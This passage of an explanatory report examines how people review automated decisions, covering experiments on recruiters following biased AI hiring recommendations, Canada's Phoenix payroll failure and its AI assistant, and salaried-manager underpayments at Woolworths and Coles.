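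The researchers generated the work histories with ChatGPT, had other people rate them, and used the four closest in quality for each job. They signalled race through names and membership of student and cultural associations. A participant who avoided the unqualified candidate had to pick three of the other four, so every shortlist had either a white or a non-white majority.

Participants filled the first vacancy without AI. For the other three, the screen showed which candidates an AI system supposedly recommended. One set of recommendations was neutral. Another had a moderate bias, using rates taken from tests of three real language models or those rates reversed to favour the other group. The third had a severe bias, recommending both candidates from one group and neither from the other. Some participants recruited for jobs paying over $110,000 a year, such as construction manager, and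 others for jobs paying under $35,000, such as housekeeper. The researchers discarded shortlists that included the unqualified candidate or were affected by an error in the recommendations, leaving 1,526 shortlists.

The table gives the estimated share of shortlists with a white majority.

| What the AI recommended | High-paid jobs | Low-paid jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 49% | 41% |
| One white and one non-white candidate | 49% | 54% |
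| White candidates more often | 75% | 70% |
| Non-white candidates more often | 25% | 23% |
| Only white candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Only non-white candidates | 9% | 14% |

Without AI, or with neutral advice, people chose evenly, and the differences between these results could be due to chance. With moderately biased advice, they chose at rates statistically indistinguishable from the AI's own. When the bias was severe, they resisted the advice slightly.

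The 90 per cent figure refers to majorities on a shortlist of three, so the effect on each candidate was smaller than it sounds. When the AI recommended only white candidates for a high-paid job, a white candidate's chance of an interview rose from about 75 per cent to 95 per cent. A non-white candidate's chance fell from about 75 per cent to 55 per cent, which is still a large penalty for people with equally good résumés.

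These participants relied too much on the AI, but their behaviour does not quite fit the definition of automation bias, because nothing in the résumés showed that a recommendation was wrong. The four candidates were equal and time was limited, so the AI's marks were a convenient way to break the tie. Each participant also saw only one severely biased set, which is too little to reveal a pattern. Real applicants usually differ more, so advice may sway recruiters less than it did here. But close calls are common in hiring, and a tool that favours the same group in all of them can do a lot of harm even if none of its recommendations looks absurd.

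A low opinion of the AI did little to protect participants from its bias. When it recommended only non-white candidates for high-paid jobs, participants who called its advice poor were still 45 percentage points less likely to choose a majority of white candidates than they were without AI. Those who called the advice unimportant shifted by an average of only 4 points when the severe bias matched common racial stereotypes, but by 49 points when it went against them. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people recognise a familiar prejudice more easily. They found this pattern in an exploratory analysis, so it needs a separate test.

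Only an implicit association test, a timed sorting exercise that employers often use in training on unconscious bias, seemed to help. Some participants took it before choosing candidates and others afterwards. Taking it first shifted choices away from racial stereotypes by about 13 per cent. For example, participants chose Black and Hispanic candidates more often for high-paid jobs.

This is weak evidence for using the test as a safeguard. The order of the tasks interacted significantly with the type of job, but no comparison between individual pairs of conditions was significant. Because the interaction was with job type rather than with the AI's advice, the test may have made people's choices less stereotyped in general without making them more resistant to that advice. Participants' test scores did not predict their decisions either.

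### Ignoring the advice and discriminating anyway

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a larger experiment with 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, reported in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025). The HR staff chose whom to hire and the bankers chose whom to lend to. Each made 12 choices between pairs of applicants, who were real people from an earlier stage of the study.

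In the hiring version, the applicants had spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers, and the professionals earned more if they chose someone who had solved more sums. The professionals saw each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and "interview" score, which came from a questionnaire on motivation and self-confidence. About a third of the professionals had no AI. The rest also saw applicants' grades from one of two programs. The generic program used all six characteristics and favoured men strongly and Germans less strongly. The fair program left out gender and nationality. The instructions explained which program each person had, and warned users of the generic one that relying on it might make them discriminate.

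The warning had no visible effect, as people followed the discriminatory program as often as the fair one. But they did not follow either very much. Even when the two applicants' grades were as far apart as possible, the professionals chose the higher-graded one only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

HR staff's own judgement was no better. The applicants they chose without AI had solved an average of 59 sums, which is not significantly different from a random choice. The average was 60 when they used either program. If they had accepted every recommendation, it would have been 65 with the generic program and 61 with the fair one.

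So HR staff who ignored the fair program gave up only about one sum, and those who ignored the generic program gave up five, worth roughly 80 euro cents. Both programs were also trained on the same applicants the staff later chose between, which probably made their advice look better than it would be for new applicants. It is therefore hard to say how unreasonable the staff were to disregard it.

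Before making any choices, the professionals stated which kinds of applicant they preferred. Germans tended to prefer Germans, and Italians tended to prefer Italians. These preferences influenced their choices about as much with AI as without it, and German professionals remained biased against Italians when they used the fair program. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper on the same experiment, concludes that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take advice from software, rather than automation bias.

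The generic program's bias still affected whom the professionals chose. Those who used it chose fewer Italians. Without AI, professionals slightly favoured women, but the program shifted their choices towards men. The conference paper and the full report's summary both say that the generic program produced a bias against women, but the report's detailed results show the preference for women reversing only among male professionals.

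Advice can have this effect even when people mostly ignore it, because small influences in the same direction add up. Suppose a program prefers the man in each of 1,000 pairs of one man and one woman, and managers who would otherwise choose men and women equally often follow it 55 per cent of the time. They hire 550 men and 450 women, a gap of 100 jobs, though each manager barely notices the program's influence.

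Gaudeul and colleagues then interviewed 13 of the professionals. When company policy and fairness conflicted, the interviewees tended to put the company first and did not see it as their place to challenge its rules. "A bank is there to make money, not to help people," said one finance professional in Germany. They also believed they could judge individual cases better than AI, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override it. Interviews with 13 volunteers cannot show how common these views are, but they suggest that some reviewers would knowingly let a biased recommendation through if they thought it served their employer.

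### What an override rate can hide

Managers who defer to a biased system can do the same damage as managers who ignore it and follow their own bias, but the records can look very different. Imagine two departments that each fill 100 jobs, choosing every time between a man and an equally qualified woman. In both, the software recommends the man 70 times. Managers in the first department accept every recommendation and hire 70 men. Managers in the second ignore the software but prefer men themselves, and they also hire 70. If their choices are unrelated to the software's, they will agree with it by chance in about 58 cases and override it in about 42.

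Women got 30 jobs in both departments, but an auditor might criticise the one with no overrides for rubber-stamping and praise the one with 42 for its independence. To find out where the imbalance comes from, an employer needs to know what the managers would have chosen without advice. Both experiments included such choices, but few workplaces record them.

Asking reviewers is not a reliable way to find out how often they follow an AI or whether it discriminates. Gaudeul and colleagues found no relation between how much people said they relied on the AI and how often they followed it. Users of the discriminatory program and users of the fair one rated their programs equally fair.

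*Should I Trust the Artificial Intelligence to Recruit?* (Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux, 2022) found a similar mismatch among 694 French professionals involved in recruitment. Participants compared two résumés for an HR manager's job, one of which matched the advertisement much better. Some received a recommendation from an algorithm, some received one from a human expert, and the rest received none. In each group that received a recommendation, half were advised to choose the weaker candidate.

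Participants said they trusted the human expert more than the algorithm, by about half a point on a nine-point scale, but wrong advice from the algorithm affected their ratings more. Without any advice, people rated the better résumé 0.54 points higher than the weaker one, on a score out of ten. With correct advice from the algorithm the gap was 0.63, but with wrong advice they rated the weaker résumé 0.20 points higher. Those who got the same wrong advice from a human expert still rated the better résumé higher, by about 0.32 points. Participants trusted wrong advice almost as much as correct advice, which suggests that many never noticed it was wrong.

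This is closer to automation bias in the strict sense, because the résumés did show who was better. The difference may not have been very clear, though, since only 62.5 per cent of participants in a pilot without advice ranked the better résumé first. The experiment is therefore most informative about cases where recruiters have some evidence of their own but are not sure of it.

### Recruiters at work in Denmark

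Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, also works as a recruitment agency. For each vacancy, its recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs and usually contact 15 to 25 people. Since 2023 the software has first shown them a list of 100 recommended candidates, which they can use or skip. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) analysed 58,765 vacancies over 27 months. Recruiters looked at the list for 37,070 vacancies and skipped it for the rest. Kaya works for Jobindex, and the two researchers used the company's data to study oversight in recruiters' ordinary work.

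The researchers measured fairness by dividing the rate at which women were chosen by the rate at which men were chosen. Suppose the database holds 4,000 available CVs from women and 5,000 from men, and recruiters contact 64 women and 100 men. That is 1.6 per cent of the women and 2 per cent of the men, so the ratio is 1.6 ÷ 2 = 0.8. A ratio of 1 would mean equal rates, or 80 women contacted for every 100 men in this database. American regulators use 0.8 as a rule of thumb for when a difference deserves attention.

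| Candidates | Ratio |
|---|---|
| The AI's top candidates, if recruiters had contacted them automatically | 0.699 |
| People contacted when the recruiter skipped the list | 0.813 |
| People contacted when the recruiter looked at the list | 0.854 |
| – of these, people from the AI's list | 0.791 |
| – of these, people found by searching afterwards | 0.876 |

The candidates recruiters found themselves after seeing the AI's list were the most balanced group. Kaya and Bogers conclude that combining the list with recruiters' own searches works better than either alone, and that seeing the list improves the search that follows.

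The second conclusion is less secure because the comparison is not randomised. Recruiters decided for each vacancy whether to use the list, often based on how difficult the job seemed and which industry it was in. The AI's lists for the two sets of vacancies already differed before any recruiter had contacted anyone. The ratio among its top candidates was 0.710 for vacancies where recruiters looked at the list and 0.699 for all vacancies, which implies roughly 0.68 for the ones they skipped. The difference between the two sets was therefore about 0.03 among top candidates, and it was nearly 0.05 on the full lists of 100.

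The final results differed by 0.041. (The paper prints 0.063, which is the gap between 0.876 and 0.813.) Much of the apparent benefit of looking at the list could therefore come from the kinds of jobs recruiters chose to use it for.

Comparisons within the same vacancies avoid this problem and support the first half of the conclusion. Where recruiters looked at the list, automatically contacting its top candidates would have given a ratio of 0.710. The candidates they picked from it had a ratio of 0.791, and those they added from their own searches had a ratio of 0.876. The recruiters corrected some of the imbalance in the software's suggestions, and corrected more when they could look elsewhere.

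How they did so is unclear, since Jobindex hides candidates' names, photographs and gender from recruiters. Kaya and Bogers suggest that recruiters may have aimed for diversity, perhaps without realising it. They also found that the ratio rose at each stage, from 0.734 among the candidates recruiters saw in the results to 0.783 among those whose details they opened and 0.854 among those they contacted. This may be because reading a full CV reveals relevant experience that the algorithm had undervalued, and does so more often for women.

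The measure is also limited because it treats every available CV as equally suitable for every vacancy. If Jobindex handled many vacancies for electricians, men would have a higher contact rate even if nobody discriminated. An acceptable average can also hide large differences between occupations. When the researchers compared candidates within each job category, the ratio was 0.37 in telecommunications and 2.43 for medical secretaries, and women had the lower contact rate in 85 per cent of categories.

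The recruiters worked with the same algorithm for 27 months, and there is no sign that they became complacent and gradually stopped correcting its list. The gender balance of the people they contacted after using the list improved over that time. The balance of the algorithm's lists for those jobs also improved, although nobody had retrained it, so a change in the database may explain part of the trend.

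### Why the results differ

Professional experience alone does not seem to explain the difference. The Washington participants came from an online panel, while the Jobindex recruiters were doing their own jobs. But the HR staff in the Joint Research Centre's experiment were also professionals, and they neither chose well nor removed the bias. Their experience may have helped them little in guessing how many sums a stranger could do. They also got no feedback during the task, whereas candidates at Jobindex can tell recruiters whether a suggested job suits them.

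The kind of choice probably matters more. Both experiments made participants choose from a handful of preselected candidates, so those who distrusted the AI could do little except pick someone else from the same group. Jobindex recruiters could reject the whole list and search 180,000 other CVs, and the most balanced results came from that extra search.

An open search also gives the reviewer independent information. A recruiter at Jobindex who thinks the list is missing good people can look for them. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, by contrast, the professionals had the same six facts about each applicant as the generic program, and the fair program had all of these except gender and nationality. The professionals therefore had little basis for disagreeing with either program apart from their own preferences. The Washington participants had full résumés, but the researchers had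 deliberately made these equally good. A careful reviewer in either study could not have found a fact that proved the recommendation wrong.

It is unclear why the Washington participants followed the advice so closely when the European professionals hardly followed it at all. The European professionals had just written down their own preferences, and the screen broke down the program's grade by characteristic, which made it easy to see where they disagreed with it. The Washington participants got a plain recommendation and a time limit. Any of these differences could be responsible, as could the choice of participants or the task. Nobody has yet varied these features one at a time in a single experiment, so any explanation is a guess.

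The evidence shows that people do not consistently defer to machines or consistently distrust them. It also gives employers little reason to expect fairness from a reviewer who can only accept or reject a candidate.

### When AI also prepares the evidence

Independent information may be getting scarcer in recruitment. Surati, Bellini and Black (2026), in *Resume-ing Control*, interviewed 22 recruiting professionals in the United States, most of them in late 2025, about their use of generative AI. The interviewees generally believed they made the final decisions and AI did only minor tasks. But those tasks included defining the qualifications for a job, writing the scoring guides for interviews and summarising what candidates had said. By the time a recruiter compared two candidates, AI had often helped set the criteria and select which parts of the interviews the recruiter would read about.

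Many of the recruiters also felt they had little choice about using AI. Their managers wanted it adopted, applicants were using it to write their applications, and they were under pressure to work faster. They reported only marginal gains in efficiency. Surati and colleagues saw signs that recruiters were losing skills, especially junior recruiters, who had less experience of working unaided.

The study included only people who used generative AI in hiring, and it relied on their own accounts. It did not compare their decisions with those of recruiters working without AI, so it cannot show that any candidate lost a job because of a summary. But the working arrangement it describes is very different from the one at Jobindex. A recruiter who doubts an AI ranking cannot use the interview notes as an independent check if the same system wrote them. The recruiter would have to go back to the recording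 or speak to the candidate, which takes the time that the summary was supposed to save.

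## Canada's Phoenix payroll: automation that removed the people who caught errors

Before Canada's government replaced its payroll system in 2016, it closed about 1,200 pay specialists' jobs. Many federal departments lost their specialists, and after the change they could no longer open the pay system and correct records themselves. By April 2017, about half of all federal employees were getting paycheques with errors.

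Most of the evidence comes from the Auditor General, who audits the federal government for Parliament. It describes a project that went wrong in several ways. The loss of the specialists explains part of the damage, but nobody has measured how much.

### Cutting the advisors before the software worked

Under the old arrangement, each department had its own pay advisors, who processed pay, answered employees' questions and corrected errors. According to the Auditor General of Canada's *Phoenix Pay Problems* (2017), about 2,000 of them served 290,000 employees in 101 departments and agencies, and did by hand much of what a 40-year-old computer system could not. In 2009 the government decided to replace that system and move the pay work of 46 departments to a new Pay Centre in Miramichi, New Brunswick. Public Services and Procurement Canada, which runs the federal payroll, was in charge of both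 changes.

Between 2012 and early 2016, the 46 departments lost about 1,200 advisor positions. They were replaced by 460 advisors and 90 support staff in Miramichi, so each new advisor had to do the work of 2.6 old ones. The new Phoenix software was supposed to make up for the lost staff and help save about $70 million a year. The other 55 departments kept their advisors, who numbered about 800.

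Phoenix had to apply over 80,000 pay rules from more than 105 collective agreements and other contracts covering federal employees. The procurement department bought a commercial payroll package and added more than 200 custom programs to handle the rules and exchange data with 34 HR systems.

In 2012 IBM, the contractor, estimated that building and implementing Phoenix would cost $274 million, but the approved budget was $155 million. The Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018) reports that the executives in charge did not ask for more money. Instead, they removed or postponed more than 100 pay functions, left others untested and cut the gap between the two launch dates from seven months to two. One of the missing functions was retroactive pay, which a payroll needs whenever somebody reports a change late. Nobody recalculated the expected savings,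 although these depended on functions the executives had removed or postponed.

The department had listed 984 functions that pay advisors would need at launch. Auditors examined 111 of them and found that 30 were missing. A fifth of the other 81 had failed their tests, and the department never retested those functions. It also did not test Phoenix as a whole system, and pay advisors did not complete their final round of testing.

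In June 2015, the executives cancelled a pilot that would have tested Phoenix under real conditions in one department while the old system kept paying people. They did so because Phoenix had major defects and there was no time to reschedule the pilot without delaying the launch. The defects were a good reason to delay both, but 34 departments moved to Phoenix on 24 February 2016 and the other 67 on 21 April.

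The department finished its contingency plan less than two weeks before the first launch. The plan mostly covered what to do if Phoenix stopped working, with little on what to do if it kept running but paid people the wrong amounts.

### What became of the review step

Departments still had to review and authorise pay before it went out. A hypothetical clerk, whose department uses the Pay Centre, fills in for her supervisor for two months and is owed the supervisor's higher rate, known as acting pay. The table compares the official process with what the auditors found in 2017.

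| Step | In practice |
|---|---|
| 1. The clerk or her manager requests the change | Departments sent in many requests late, but Phoenix expected changes as they happened |
| 2. Her department enters it in its own HR system | All seven departments that the auditors examined had trouble supplying accurate data on time |
| 3. An advisor in Miramichi enters more data in Phoenix | Advisors could not use parts of Phoenix for about five of every ten working days |
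| 4. Phoenix calculates the pay | It could not process late acting-pay requests automatically until March 2017, and 40 per cent still needed some manual work after that |
| 5. Her department reviews the amount and authorises payment | Staff often got last-minute notice of when they could look, and sometimes could not look at all |
| 6. The clerk receives her paycheque | If it is wrong, somebody has to submit a new request, which joins the queue |

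The advisors lost days in step 3 because of a defect that the procurement department discovered only after launch. Entering certain data while Phoenix was calculating pay caused errors, so the department restricted access during the calculation. Advisors also told the auditors that Phoenix often rejected their entries for reasons they didn't know, and that they had to re-enter the data.

Departmental reviewers worked evenings and weekends when they could not see the pay at any other time. The Auditor General concluded that they might have missed some errors because they could not always check the pay. If a department authorised pay it had been unable to look at, it had not actually reviewed that pay, even if its reviewers were conscientious.

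Two years after Phoenix launched, Canadian Heritage's internal *Audit of the PCH Pay System Control Environment* (2018) found that the federal culture department had no formal process for detecting wrong payments. Its staff could handle only unpaid leave, returns from leave and terminations in Phoenix, and everything else had to go through Miramichi. Some offices compared what Phoenix had paid with the salaries forecast in the finance system, often using spreadsheets, but each had its own method.

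That comparison would reveal a missing salary, but it would be much less useful for checking whether an overtime payment followed the collective agreement. It would also miss a wrong rate if the forecast used the same wrong rate. A new reporting tool was supposed to flag probable errors but could not yet do so properly. The person who entered data in the HR system also checked it.

Canadian Heritage had not expected to need a way to find pay errors, because it had been assured that Phoenix was sufficiently tested. Its auditors still concluded that it had a "functional control environment" for what it could control, and that its separation of financial duties worked. A department can have such controls and still pay people wrongly, because separating duties makes it harder for one person to create and approve a false payment but does not help the approver determine the right amount. In March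 2018 the department had 7,057 pay cases open for more than 30 days, affecting 2,631 current and former employees.

### Why the department took four months to see the problem

In the Auditor General's sample, 30 per cent of employees had an error in their pay in April 2016, and 51 per cent had one a year later. Over the whole financial year, 62 per cent had at least one error. A third of departments had already moved to Phoenix by April 2016, so the 30 per cent figure is not the old system's error rate. The errors include late pay as well as wrong amounts, whether caused by the software or by the data people entered.

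The Pay Centre's queue grew from 95,600 outstanding requests just before launch to 494,500 in June 2017. Some of these were routine requests, such as a change of address, rather than errors. But employees waited more than three months on average for changes that the rules required within about 30 days. By then the government owed 51,000 people a total of $228 million and had overpaid 59,000 others by a total of $295 million.

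Employees complained from the start, but the procurement department took four months to recognise that it had a serious problem and about another year to understand it better. At first it believed that many of the errors came from staff who did not understand how to enter information. This explanation was partly true, but it was also convenient for the department, which had built the software.

The department had no good way of finding out how many pay errors there were or what caused them. It did not track errors, and told the auditors that it could not be expected to, because the causes were too varied. Its count of outstanding requests left out problems that employees had reported online or through its call centre, along with requests that it thought were duplicates or made no financial difference. The auditors' own count was 29 per cent higher. When the Pay Centre in Miramichi rejected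 a request, neither it nor most departments kept a copy, so nobody could check the rejections for a common cause. Sixteen months after launch, the department had analysed 6 of Phoenix's 200 custom programs.

A department's own advisor might have connected related complaints, but they now sat among hundreds of thousands of requests in Miramichi. This resembles the stage suggested earlier, at which errors stop reaching anyone who can see a pattern.

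### A failed project or a case of complacency?

There is a good case for leaving Phoenix out of any discussion of complacency. Thousands of people had not received their salaries, which was obvious without a vigilant reviewer. The Auditor General called the project "an incomprehensible failure of project management and oversight" and found that the department knew about many of the critical weaknesses before launch. Arianne Reza, the department's deputy minister, similarly told MPs that the government had underestimated what it meant to change the software and the organisation of pay work at the same time (House of Commons Standing Committee on Public Accounts, *Evidence*, 2026).

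Most of this objection is right. Complacency usually follows a long run of correct results, and Phoenix never produced one. The reviewers' weekend work also shows that they had not lost interest. The executives checked far less than the known defects warranted, which fits the wording of the definition, but a fixed budget and a launch date explain their decisions better than misplaced trust does. The government removed the people who knew the rules without first seeing a run of clean checks, so Phoenix does not support the idea that organisations stop reviewing because their checks find nothing.

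The objection is weaker where it relies on complaints. Employees notice when their salary is missing, but they may not notice an overpayment, and in 2017 more people were overpaid than underpaid. In CityNews' *Public servant 'scared' to retire due to problems with Phoenix pay system* (2026), a federal employee says she received back pay in 2019, then a letter in February 2026 stating that the payment was based on wrong information and that she owed about $10,500. She disputes this. Castanet's *Phoenix pay errors continue to haunt public service a decade after launch* reports a $35,000 claim against another employee for overpayments going back to 2017. These two accounts don't show how common such cases are, but they show that the complaints of 2016 did not reveal every error.

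The effect of the missing advisors is harder to judge. The best sign that the staffing cuts did harm on their own comes from the year before Phoenix, when the old software still calculated everybody's pay. Outstanding requests at Miramichi rose from 41,800 in January 2015 to 95,600 in January 2016. Some of that increase came from departments transferring their existing files to the centre rather than from a shortage of staff.

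The Auditor General could not get figures for outstanding requests in the 55 departments that kept their advisors, which rules out a comparison with the departments that lost theirs. Of the seven departments the auditors examined, the two that processed their own pay had the same difficulties as the other five in getting timely and accurate information into Phoenix, so having in-house advisors was evidently not enough to make the system work.

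The government later opened temporary pay offices, hired more people at Miramichi and trained new advisors. By March 2025 the Pay Centre had more than 1,800 compensation professionals, according to the Government of Canada's *Current operations*. That is over three times the 550 originally planned, and more than the 1,200 advisors whose jobs had disappeared. The increase shows that 550 people could not cope with Phoenix as launched. It does not show how many a working Phoenix would have needed, because part of the extra work is clearing up old errors.

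In a statement on the tenth anniversary of Phoenix, the Professional Institute of the Public Service of Canada, a union, said that the government had already lost the people who knew how to repair the system by the time it ran into trouble (PIPSC, 2026). The union has an obvious interest in saying so, but the hiring supports its claim. Pay advisors had both caught and repaired errors, and the evidence from Phoenix is much stronger on their role in repairing errors than on their role in catching them. More advisors might not have prevented many of the wrong calculations, but they could have corrected more of them within weeks, before each error led to further requests, recoveries and tax problems.

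The order of events made this much worse. An employer can wait to cut its experts' jobs until it has measured the new software's error rate, but if it cuts them first and the software then fails, it has to recruit and train replacements in the middle of a crisis. Delaying the whole change by a year would have cost the government about $70 million in expected savings, plus the cost of keeping the project going. Castanet reports that by 2026 taxpayers had spent about $5 billion to launch and fix Phoenix, which equals roughly 70 years of those savings.

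### The backlog in 2026 and the move to Dayforce

Ten years after Phoenix launched, the Pay Centre was still working through old cases. The Auditor General of Canada's *Modernizing the Pay System* (2026) counted 233,653 overdue transactions on 30 September 2025, affecting 133,619 employees. Two-thirds were more than a year old, and 7 per cent were more than six. The total had fallen from a peak of 447,080 during the previous two and a half years.

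The department's figures were again lower than the auditors'. Its dashboard, reproduced in Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Standing Committee on Public Accounts* (2026), implies about 186,000 overdue transactions in late September 2025. By the same measure, the number fell to 132,000 by late March 2026. The better-known March total of 206,000 includes 74,000 transactions that were not yet late. The department also excluded the time it spent verifying its own work or waiting for documents, so its reported processing times were shorter than employees' actual waits.

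Accuracy figures need similar care. The department reported that pay was 98.4 per cent accurate on average at the end of 2025. The Auditor General found that 29 per cent of employees had an error in their basic or acting pay in 2024–25. These sound contradictory, but they may not be. Employees are paid every two weeks. If 1.6 per cent of paycheques are wrong and the errors fall at random, the share of employees with at least one error in 26 paycheques is

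1 − 0.984²⁶ ≈ 34 per cent.

Errors tend to affect the same people repeatedly, which would lower that share, and the two figures cover different periods and possibly different kinds of error. Still, a payroll can be more than 98 per cent accurate on any given payday and pay a third of its employees incorrectly at least once during a year.

The causes have changed too. About two-thirds of the errors that auditors found for 2024–25 came from data entry and the rest from delays. Karen Hogan, the Auditor General, told the Public Accounts committee that the calculation was no longer the problem. A reviewer who only recalculates pay will therefore miss most of these errors, because the system calculates correctly from a wrong start date or job grade. To catch data-entry errors, a reviewer has to compare the entry with the original document.

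The government is replacing Phoenix, and more than 30 HR systems, with Dayforce, a commercial product. It began testing Dayforce with real employee data in June 2026 and plans to move three organisations to it in 2027. Officials told the committee that every function would be in place and tested before anyone moved, and that they would run both systems in parallel for all 400,000-plus employees and compare the results. If they do this, they will avoid the worst mistakes of 2016.

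The schedule is a reason for doubt. In January 2026 the department brought the completion date forward by three years, to March 2031, partly to avoid the cost of running two systems for longer. The Auditor General warned that this could leave less time for testing, training and clearing the backlog. Reza said the department would extend the transition if the risks were too high. PIPSC wants the government to keep its pay experts until the replacement has proved stable. According to a Canadian Press story carried by Castanet, a department spokesperson would not say whether pay centre staff would face job cuts.

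### Who checks the AI assistant

Since 2024 the Pay Centre has also used an Artificial Intelligence Virtual Assistant (AIVA) on some pay cases. According to Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for the prototype, the assistant gathers the data on a case, compares them with the relevant collective agreement and procedures, and gives a compensation advisor a summary with recommendations. For example, it can flag that the salary on file does not match the agreed rate for the employee's grade. The first cases were requests for acting pay more than a year old.

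The assistant lists the steps behind each recommendation, and the advisor can check them, amend the result and make the final decision. The system is designed to record every recommendation and override. The Hill Times' *PSPC using an AI bot named 'Ava' to help clear Phoenix pay* reports that by June 2025 the plan had shifted towards simpler cases. Alex Benay, the official in charge, said that machines would do the initial work on these and humans would review it, while people handled the complex cases. He also hoped for what the newspaper called "partial or full automation" of 160,000 cases, which left the extent of human review unclear. Public Services and Procurement Canada was firmer in its August 2026 answers to employees, *Integrated strategy for human resources and pay*, which say that advisors must review and approve each case.

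No published figure shows how accurate the assistant is. The impact assessment, the progress reports and the August answers do not give the share of its recommendations that are right, how often advisors override them or how many of its mistakes they catch. The published figures on the assistant are about speed. The impact assessment reports a 22 per cent cut in handling time for old acting-pay cases. Benay told a parliamentary committee that the efficiency gain was 30 per cent, according to testimony on openparliament.ca. In a video, the Government of Canada promised to reduce an hour's work to less than ten minutes. The 98.4 per cent accuracy figure is for the whole payroll and does not measure the assistant's accuracy. For the 2026 audit, the Auditor General's staff reviewed documents on the Pay Centre's use of AI but reported no finding on its accuracy.

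So far the assistant may have handled too few cases to affect the payroll much. The Government of Canada wanted it to support 160,000 cases by June 2026, but its *Integrated strategy for human resources and pay* put that work at 9 per cent complete at the end of 2025. A government quarterly report puts it at 14.38 per cent. Automation of all kinds handled about 26 per cent of the Pay Centre's processed transactions in the six months to late September 2025, and about 20 per cent in the next six months. The backlog fell faster in the second period mainly because fewer new requests arrived.

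In principle, these advisors are much better placed than the departmental reviewers of 2016 because they can see the case, have the authority to change it and know the pay rules. However, they may not have enough time. The impact assessment lists not having to look up information manually as a benefit, but looking up the rule is also how an advisor would discover that the assistant had used the wrong one. If a case really takes ten minutes instead of an hour, much of the saving probably comes from skipping that search. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *GC HR and Pay* describes a second tool that searches pay policies and links to the original documents. An advisor could use it to check a rule quickly without relying on AIVA's summary.

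The assistant could still make pay more accurate overall, because most of the remaining errors come from data entry and people are bad at the tedious work of comparing thousands of records with the rules. But mistakes could do more harm than the impact assessment suggests. It rates the effect on people's economic interests as "little to no impact" and describes any harm as brief because advisors can reverse mistakes. It also includes no plan for a separate process for employees to challenge a decision. If advisors approved wrong results in 1 per cent of 160,000 cases, 1,600 cases would be wrong. Mistakes can also surface years later, as they did for the employee who got a letter in 2026 about a payment from 2019.

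The override log alone will not show whether advisors catch the assistant's mistakes. To find out, the department could have experienced advisors rework a random sample of closed cases without the assistant and compare the results.

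## Underpaid for years: payroll rules nobody rechecked in Australia and New Zealand

For years, Australia's two largest supermarket chains and New Zealand's public hospitals each repeated the same underpayments because their payroll rules were wrong or took no account of the hours people worked. Staff still received wages, so nothing seemed wrong. The failure of Canada's Phoenix payroll system was public because thousands of people missed their salaries.

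### A salary that stops being enough

In Australia, legal instruments called awards set minimum pay for whole industries, including overtime and weekend rates. An employer may pay an annual salary instead, but it must cover what the employee would have earned under the award for the hours they actually worked. Woolworths and Coles paid their department managers annual salaries.

In an invented example with simplified rates, a bakery manager's award minimum is $25 an hour for the first 76 hours of a fortnight and $37.50 an hour after that. The employer expects 80 hours a fortnight and sets an annual salary of $59,800, or $2,300 a fortnight.

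| Fortnight | Hours | Award minimum | Salary | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As rostered | 80 | $2,050 | $2,300 | +$250 |
| One extra hour on each of ten shifts | 90 | $2,425 | $2,300 | −$125 |
| Two extra hours on each of ten shifts | 100 | $2,800 | $2,300 | −$500 |

The spare $250 covers six hours and 40 minutes of unplanned overtime. Managers at Coles generally had a 40-hour weekly roster but worked about one hour more per shift, according to *FWO takes action against Coles Supermarkets* (2021), a statement from the Fair Work Ombudsman, which enforces Australian pay law. At the invented rates, a manager who did that all year would lose $3,250.

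Payroll software would not normally flag this underpayment, because an exception report typically picks out pay that has changed, and a salaried manager's pay is the same every fortnight. The time clock records the extra hours, but unless somebody sets up a rule to calculate pay for them under the award, the software has no other figure to compare with the $2,300. Even a payroll officer who recalculated the payslip from the contract would get $2,300. When Woolworths Group (2019) disclosed its underpayments, it confirmed that the managers had received everything they were owed under their contracts.

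### How the shortfalls came to light

A 2019 review at Woolworths found that some salaried managers were earning less than other store staff paid under a new collective agreement. In October that year the company announced that it had underpaid about 5,700 people. It estimated the cost at $200 million to $300 million, assuming the underpayments went back to 2010, when the award took effect. Coles announced its own review less than four months later.

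The Fair Work Ombudsman then examined one year of records for 70 Woolworths managers. It alleged in *FWO takes action against Woolworths* (2021) that the company had underpaid them by $1.17 million, with individual shortfalls ranging from $289 to $85,905, and still owed $713,395 after back-payments. It also alleged that Coles had underpaid 7,805 people by $113.8 million in just over three years, an average of about $14,600 each, including more than $100,000 each for 44 of them.

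The same pay rule did little harm to one manager and cost another more than many people earn in a year, because they worked different hours. This range matters for anybody designing a check, because an employer that tested the salary against an average manager's hours could easily have concluded that it was high enough.

Sandra Parker, who headed the regulator at the time, said employers "cannot take a 'set-and-forget' approach to paying their workers". She said salaries that failed to cover award entitlements were a persistent problem in businesses of all sizes.

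### The Federal Court's ruling

The regulator sued both companies, and managers brought class actions. Justice Perram (2025), in *Fair Work Ombudsman v Woolworths Group Limited*, decided many of the legal questions in all four cases together. He found that neither company had tracked what the award entitled these managers to. Both had repaid some money by then, so much of the argument was about how to calculate the rest.

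The most expensive question was about set-off, counting pay above the minimum towards other amounts the employer owes. Woolworths' contracts let it do this over 26 weeks. Suppose the bakery manager works the normal roster for nine fortnights, then two extra hours a shift for the four fortnights before Christmas. The salary exceeds the minimum by a total of $2,250 over the first nine fortnights and falls short by a total of $2,000 over the last four. If the employer can pool all 13 fortnights, it owes nothing.

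Perram ruled that it cannot, so this employer would owe the $2,000. The award requires employers to pay certain amounts, and only an actual payment can meet that obligation. The company makes 13 separate fortnightly payments, and each counts only towards what falls due in that fortnight. It never pays the 26-week total, which he called "an accounting abstraction". He applied the same reasoning to Coles' contracts.

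The companies also lost on record-keeping. Employers must record overtime hours, and Woolworths and Coles argued that their rosters and clock-in data already contained that information. Perram was willing to assume that someone could work out the overtime by comparing the two. But a record must be readily accessible to an inspector and available to an employee who asks for it, and he held that two sets of data that still had to be analysed did not qualify. Woolworths also argued that it did not have to record entitlements it had never separately paid. He wrote that this reading would relieve employers of keeping records "by the simple expedient of not keeping them".

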